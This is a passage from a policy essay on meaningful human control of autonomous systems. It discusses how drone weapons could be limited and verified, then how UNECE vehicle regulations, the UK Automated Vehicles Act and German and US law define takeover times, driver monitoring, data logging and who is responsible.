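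The case for setting limits in advance is strongest when one person supervises many machines. Suppose one officer supervises 50 drones, and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. The officer has to judge a target every 12 seconds, without a break, and would soon approve attacks by reflex. The officer might do more good by spending an hour writing clear orders about where the drones may search and when they must hold back.

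The criticism of meaningful human control is too broad, though. It applies to Asaro's requirement of a near-time decision and to Amoroso and Tamburrini's stricter levels of control, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow control from a distance. Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, which is arguably what a commander wants from a subordinate.

Mission command also depends on qualities that machines may lack. Hepworth and colleagues compare its principles, such as mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, with what machines can do, and for several of them they answer "Yes and No". A human lieutenant can often guess what the commander would want when an order is incomplete, and faces punishment for ignoring it. Because a drone can't be punished, the responsibility gap returns if it uses its initiative badly, unless the commander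 foresaw the risk.

An authority could enforce part of meaningful human control by requiring written orders. For example, a commander might give a group of drones this order: "Destroy rocket launchers on the coast road before 18:00. Do not attack within 200 metres of a building. If in doubt, do not attack." An inspector can check the time and the distance against a log. "If in doubt" is harder to check, because the drones' software needs a number for it, such as a 95 per cent match, and the commander may not know that number. A good rule would require the commander to approve the number as well as the words.

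### Limits that exist only in software

All these proposals rely on limits that a technician can often change without touching the weapon's hardware. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that can reportedly work fully autonomously. An inspector might see soldiers approve every shot, but a change of setting could remove the approval step after the inspector leaves.

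Some limits have a physical version that is harder to change.

| Limit | In software | In hardware | How someone could still defeat the hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | A timer | A battery that lasts no longer | Fit a bigger battery |
| Area | A boundary on a digital map | A short range | Launch from closer |
| Approval of each attack | A setting | A firing circuit that needs a code from the operator's device | Program the device to send codes automatically |
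| No attacks on people | A list of permitted targets | A sensor that detects only radar signals | Add a camera |

Hardware limits are crude. A drone that detects only radar signals can't pick out a person, but it may still kill the crew beside the radar or people in a nearby school. The finer distinctions that the law requires, such as whether soldiers are surrendering, can't be built into hardware and require software.

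A national inspector could at least check that a weapon still runs the software that passed its tests. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software, changes if anyone alters the program. The inspector should calculate it directly from the weapon's memory, since altered software could report the old fingerprint. If 20 drones in a fleet of 400 had unauthorised changes, checking 60 at random would give about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The same check would show whether a weapon had kept learning after approval, if the fingerprint covered the learned weights.

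The fingerprint doesn't show that the approved software is safe, especially when an enemy is trying to mislead it. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how it would prevent adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. Testers could try such tricks, for example by heating a tractor's bodywork so that it resembles a tank, but they can't anticipate all of them.

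Checking another country's weapons is much harder. Few governments would let a rival read the software that guides their missiles, and a state could pass an inspection in peacetime and load a different version once a war began. Amoroso and Tamburrini call for verification and for states to share the reasons for any exception. These measures would build some confidence but wouldn't rule out such a switch.

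Records of actual attacks may therefore be more useful than inspections beforehand. A weapon could send its target images, settings and any human approval to a secure store before impact, so the evidence survives. Jamming might block the transmission, and a government could refuse to release the records. But a treaty could require each state to keep them and show them to an agreed investigator after a strike on civilians. A state that repeatedly had none to show would at least be violating the treaty.

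## How vehicle regulations define and measure control

Vehicle inspectors have an easier job than weapons inspectors because carmakers in most countries must satisfy them before selling a car. The rules they apply rarely mention meaningful human control, but they regulate much of what the phrase covers, often through requirements stated in seconds and metres.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the most detailed example. It was written by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules are applied by countries inside and outside Europe. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations records list 57 parties. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The first version limited speed to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change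 lanes while bringing itself to an emergency stop.

The motorway car whose user is watching a film would need approval under rules like these. While the system is on, it must perform the whole driving task, obey traffic law and cause no collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Those duties are as open-ended as anything in Article 14 of the AI Act, but the regulation also sets numerical requirements for many of them.

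### Ten seconds to take over

When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. The demand must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and it must escalate within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre* at least ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on the hazard lights, aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre at once.

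When the system knows about an event in advance, such as the motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at the normal rate of braking. The system must therefore issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit, unless the car has already slowed down.

A ten-second request would come too late for a sudden obstacle. At 130 km/h the car's sensors must reach at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. The regulation instead requires the car to stop by itself before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane.

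Takeover times vary so much that some drivers will miss a ten-second deadline, so it is sensible for the regulation to divide the work between driver and car. A driver who misses the deadline usually ends up in a stationary car instead of a crash. But stopping in a motorway lane can also be dangerous, and the regulation sets no minimum share of drivers who must take over in time.

### Available, then attentive

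The system must also check that someone is there to take over. It issues a transition demand if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable, it gives a warning and, at most 15 seconds later, issues a transition demand.

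Under these limits, if a driver falls asleep just after passing a check, the system may take 30 seconds to detect it, warn for another 15 and then wait at least ten more before it begins to stop the car. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The system is responsible for driving throughout, so the delay is less alarming than it would be if the driver were supposed to be supervising.

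A driver watching a film blinks and moves their head, so they count as available. A film on the car's own screen must stop when the transition demand begins, but this rule doesn't cover a film on a phone. Approval of the car doesn't make watching a film lawful, because UNECE leaves the driver's behaviour to other rules.

When the system asks the driver to take over (a transition demand), a hand on the wheel switches it off only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors. This check can't show whether a driver who is looking at the road has understood what is happening on it. A driver can also override the system by steering with enough force. Once the system is off, the car must not slip into another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. This reduces the risk that the driver and the car each rely on the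 other to steer.

### A careful driver in numbers

British courts judge careless driving against the standard of a "competent and careful driver", and Regulation 157 uses nearly the same standard. Where the regulation has no specific rule, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. An annex provides two mathematical models of that driver as guidance.

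The driver in the first model notices a vehicle cutting in once its centre has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and starts braking 0.75 seconds later. Deceleration takes another 0.6 seconds to reach its maximum of about 7.6 metres per second squared. A cut-in counts as dangerous in this model only if a collision is less than two seconds away.

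There is also a fixed rule for cut-ins. It applies if the other vehicle keeps a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The car must then avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

measured when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the line. The formula allows 0.35 seconds for a reaction, followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared.

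If a car is travelling at 90 km/h and a van in the next lane at 72 km/h, the gap closes at 5 metres per second, and the formula gives 0.77 seconds, or 3.8 metres. The table compares two invented cut-ins by a van 2 metres wide that starts in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide.

| | Van moves sideways at 1 m/s | Van moves sideways at 0.5 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap when the tyre is 0.3 m over the line, if nobody has braked | 4.5 m | 3.0 m |
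| Gap when the model driver notices | 7.9 m | 9.8 m |
| Gap when the model driver starts to brake | 2.1 m | 4.0 m |
| Distance needed to slow to the van's speed | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Result for the model driver | Hits the van | Avoids it by 1 m |
| Does the formula require the car to avoid it? | Yes | No |

In the quick cut-in, the car has to do better than the model driver, who would hit the van at a closing speed of about 13 km/h. The regulation allows for this sometimes happening, since a machine may prevent crashes that a careful person couldn't. In the slow cut-in, the formula sets no requirement, but the model driver has more warning and avoids the van. Under the general benchmark, an authority that used this model would expect the car to avoid it too.

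The second model describes a driver who anticipates trouble and starts braking gently, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The two models won't always avoid the same crashes, so an authority should decide which one to use before a manufacturer runs the tests. Otherwise, the manufacturer will prefer the one its car passes.

The cut-in formula is probably the closest any law has come to expressing part of the tracking condition mathematically. The human reason is that people don't want to be hit, and the formula defines the situations in which the car must respond to that reason. It works because only a few quantities matter in a cut-in. Nobody has a comparable formula for deciding whether to cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist.

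### What the car records

Each car must carry a data storage system that logs when the automated system was switched on or off and how, when it issued a transition demand and why, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre or a minimum risk manoeuvre. The log also covers detected collisions, severe failures and any time the system reduced or suppressed the driver's input. Each entry includes the date, the time and a way to identify the software version. The data must survive a crash of a specified severity, and the manufacturer must protect it against tampering.

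An investigator can use the log to determine whether the person or the system was driving when a crash happened, which is often the first thing the parties dispute. The log is less useful for deciding whether a handover was fair, because entries are timed to the whole second. An interval recorded as two seconds could have lasted anywhere from just over one second to just under three. The required entries also don't include what the sensors detected or why the software braked.

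For those matters, an investigator has to turn to the manufacturer's files. To get approval, the manufacturer must explain the system's functions, limits and safety concept, and the authority uses audits and tests to check that the car matches the description. The manufacturer keeps the more confidential analysis but must open it for inspection and preserve the material for ten years after production ends. Approval doesn't shift responsibility to the authority, because the regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for the vehicle's safety throughout the system's life.

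### When the driver stays responsible

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, the Level 2 systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. Only the driver is "in charge and responsible", even when the system starts a manoeuvre.

The car must therefore monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The table gives the latest times the original 2024 text allows at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away.

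| | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First warning | 5 seconds, or 10 if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road | 5 seconds |
| Stronger warning | 15 or 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Alert to take direct control | No separate limit | 13 seconds |
| Car begins to bring itself to a stop | 25 or 30 seconds | 18 seconds |

An inspector can test these requirements with a stopwatch. But at 130 km/h, a car travels 180 metres in the five seconds before the system first warns a driver who has looked away from the road. If the system misses a stationary lorry during that time, nobody is watching for it, yet the driver is still responsible.

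The eye check also has a weakness, because a glance back at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked at a phone for 4.9 seconds and at the road for 0.2 would spend 96 per cent of the time looking away without reaching the five-second limit. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away but lets them decide how.

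In the introduction to the regulation, UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring doesn't directly measure cognitive disengagement, so a driver who stares at the road while thinking about work will pass. Manufacturers must provide free information about the system's limits and must not describe the system misleadingly, but the authority can't guarantee that drivers read or understand the information. UNECE also warns in the introduction that people tend to supervise a system less closely as it improves.

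Another provision of the regulation seems inconsistent with this. It states that systems may not always be able to follow every country's traffic rules, and that the driver's involvement "is deemed to compensate" for that. This is an assumption, and the evidence on people who monitor automation gives little reason to assume that a driver will reliably catch the violations the software misses. Under this rule, the driver is responsible for those violations.

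The regulation's wording usefully separates duties that need different evidence. "Shall" means the system must always comply, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" covers results that circumstances may sometimes prevent. "Shall be designed to" covers duties that an inspector can check more easily by examining the design than by watching the car. For example, the system *shall* let the driver switch it off at any time, *shall aim to* avoid a collision it detects, and *shall be designed to* ensure that the driver stays engaged. A law on human control of other machines could borrow these distinctions to avoid confusing design goals with guaranteed results.

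### The new rules for automated driving

Regulation 157 covers one function on one type of road. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two broader sets of rules for automated driving systems, including those in vehicles without driver controls. One, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The other, No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale.

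Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, and unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported instead that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

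The new rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, describe a shift away from strict pass-or-fail criteria towards safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, contrasts this approach with a single "bright-line" measure of performance. According to Sidley, authorities could still require audits, demonstrations or further tests if they doubted the argument.

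The change makes sense because no authority could write a cut-in formula for every event on a city street, and because monitoring can produce evidence that a test track can't. If 10,000 cars each drive 30,000 kilometres a year, they cover 300 million kilometres in total. A year without a certain kind of crash would give 95 per cent confidence that it happens less than once per 100 million kilometres.

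The trade-off is a less definite threshold. The system must again perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver, but manufacturers have more freedom to decide what that means. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a working-group proposal for the official guidance, calls this driver a "general concept" and does not presume that any method of comparison is better than another. Manufacturers would have to explain and justify the method they choose.

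That choice could decide the result. If human drivers as a whole had two serious crashes per ten million kilometres, sober and attentive drivers had one, and an automated car had 1.5, the car would be safer than human drivers as a whole but more dangerous than the sober and attentive ones. "Competent and careful" clearly suggests a comparison with the sober and attentive drivers, but a manufacturer still has to decide which drivers to leave out of the data, and an authority has to notice if the manufacturer has left out too few.

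Some details about when a person can take over driving are also unsettled. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, explains that the rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user", a person who must be ready to take over, from those that don't. According to GlobalAutoRegs, four countries and a road safety group proposed a clarification in October 2026 for systems that don't need a fallback user. If a user asks to take over, the system should begin the handover only if it can detect that the person is available to drive. Without that check, a drowsy passenger could become the driver of a moving car by pressing a button.

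The rules may improve the evidence after a crash, since they require vehicles to store data relevant to safety. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment to the global regulation, proposed in May 2026, that specified images covering seven seconds before and after an event. Images would help an investigator judge whether the car should have detected a pedestrian, which the log under Regulation 157 can't show.

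### Who answers under national law

National law, not technical approval, has to determine whom the police should prosecute when an approved car runs a red light. Countries differ on which person or company that is.

Britain already lists vehicles that it recognises as self-driving, and the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes how lane-keeping systems approved under Regulation 157 fit in. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes much further and divides responsibility among three parties:

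- **The authorised self-driving entity**, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives itself. It must keep the vehicle safe and legal for as long as the authorisation lasts.
- **The user-in-charge** is a person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't driving. This person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but still has other duties, such as insuring it.
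- **The licensed operator** oversees journeys in vehicles that have no user-in-charge, and has to detect problems and deal with them.

The user-in-charge loses immunity if they fail to take over within the time allowed by a transition demand. The film watcher would therefore not be guilty of speeding while the car drove itself, but could be guilty of careless driving after ignoring the demand. The vehicle must still be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. These rules match responsibility to ability better than a rule that makes the person in the driver's seat responsible for everything, if ordinary people have enough time to take over.

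The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Authorities can fine the company or require it to correct a fault, and withholding safety information from them can be a crime. A regulator can therefore act against a company that hid a known defect without proving that one of its engineers caused a particular crash.

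Germany's road traffic law, as amended in 2021, allows driverless vehicles in approved areas and requires a *technical supervisor* for them. The supervisor must be a human being who can switch the driving function off and approve certain manoeuvres, but doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone fulfils the role.

The law also gives the supervisor a specific decision to make. If a driverless shuttle finds a fallen tree in its lane and can get past only by crossing a solid line, it must first put itself in a safe state. It then proposes a way to continue and sends the supervisor data about the scene. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre, but the vehicle must not carry it out if it would endanger people.

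A human supervisor, not the software, decides when the vehicle may break a traffic rule and answers for that decision. This neatly solves part of the problem researchers faced in Delft, where their test car was stuck behind a cyclist at a solid line. It still depends on the supervisor's attention, and the law sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a car before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects, seek recalls and require crash reports. Its guidance on automated driving is voluntary. On 31 July 2026, the agency asked for comments on what an updated version should cover, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

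American states set most traffic law, including who counts as the driver. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as its operator under traffic law. A 2024 California law lets police send a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These laws identify a responsible party, but that party can differ from state to state. American regulators also tend to assess whether a system is good enough after it is on the road, whereas type approval requires a manufacturer to persuade an authority beforehand.

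### Tracking and tracing in vehicle law

None of these laws sets out to apply the tracking and tracing conditions, but most of their devices serve one or the other.

| Device | Condition it mainly serves | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-in formula and following distances | Tracking | Reasons other than avoiding collisions |
| Competent-driver benchmark | Tracking | Which driver, and how to measure one |
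| Duty to obey traffic rules | Tracking | When breaking a rule would be better |
| Transition demand | Tracing, since it tells a person that the task is becoming theirs | Whether they understand the situation |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | Neither directly; it is a backup for when a person fails | Who should answer for a badly chosen stopping place |
| Checks on hands, eyes and availability | Tracing | The driver's thoughts and knowledge |
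| Data log | Tracing | Why the software acted as it did |
| Safety case and manufacturer's files | Both | Whether any one person understands the whole argument |
| Authorised company or operator | Tracing, in part | A human being who knows the system and expects to answer for it |
| Technical supervisor | Both | How many vehicles one person can handle |

### Is a safety benchmark enough?

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop with 11 experts from universities, applied research, industry and government. The participants found current policies vague and said that regulators interpret them differently. In particular, they pointed to a lack of clear legal guidance on how to build meaningful human control into automated driving and assess it. They also warned that naming a liable party doesn't settle who is really responsible.

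The workshop is modest evidence. Eleven invited people heard a presentation on why meaningful human control matters before they discussed where it was missing, so their agreement that it was essential isn't surprising. The paper summarizes their discussions, and the participants didn't rank the problems.

Some of the complaints also apply more to Regulation 171 than to Regulation 157. The experts thought it unrealistic to expect a Level 3 driver to intervene when necessary, and Calvert and Zgonnikov describe that driver as having to stay vigilant at all times. Regulation 157 requires the driver to be available, not constantly vigilant, and allows at least ten seconds to respond in ordinary cases. If nobody responds, it requires the car to stop, which is the kind of backup the experts found lacking. The experts also wanted certification to continue through software updates. Regulation 157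 already requires manufacturers to report every modification of an approved vehicle type, and the authority then decides whether more tests are needed.

Their strongest point is that authorities can no longer sensibly assess drivers and vehicles separately. A driving examiner tests whether someone can drive an ordinary car, and a vehicle inspector tests whether the car gives the right warnings, but neither has to check whether this driver can supervise this car. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) similarly criticises the law for assigning people responsibility they can't reasonably fulfil, and calls for governments to write meaningful human control explicitly into regulation.

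The opposing view is that a safety benchmark is enough, and the new UN rules come close to it. Their central principle, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. If a driverless taxi meets that standard and its operator pays for any harm, it isn't obvious what a further duty of "control" would add. Such a duty might lead to more deaths if it kept a safe car off the road because nobody could explain its software, or made companies add a human supervisor who performed worse than the machine.

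This argument is persuasive for vehicles that never depend on a person to prevent a crash, but it is incomplete. People want more from a car than safety, and a taxi that stopped whenever it was unsure might rarely hit anyone but could block an ambulance. Vehicle law already addresses some of these cases individually. Regulation 157, for instance, lets a suitably equipped car leave its lane to make way for emergency vehicles where traffic rules or common practice call for it. Crash victims also need someone who can explain what happened, so the named company, the log and the files matter even when the car has met the benchmark.

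When a system relies on a person to supervise it, as a Level 2 car does, its safety depends on how well that person does so. Testing the car alone therefore can't establish that the car and driver together match a careful human driver. An authority would also need to test ordinary drivers, ideally after several weeks with the car, when they have had time to become complacent.
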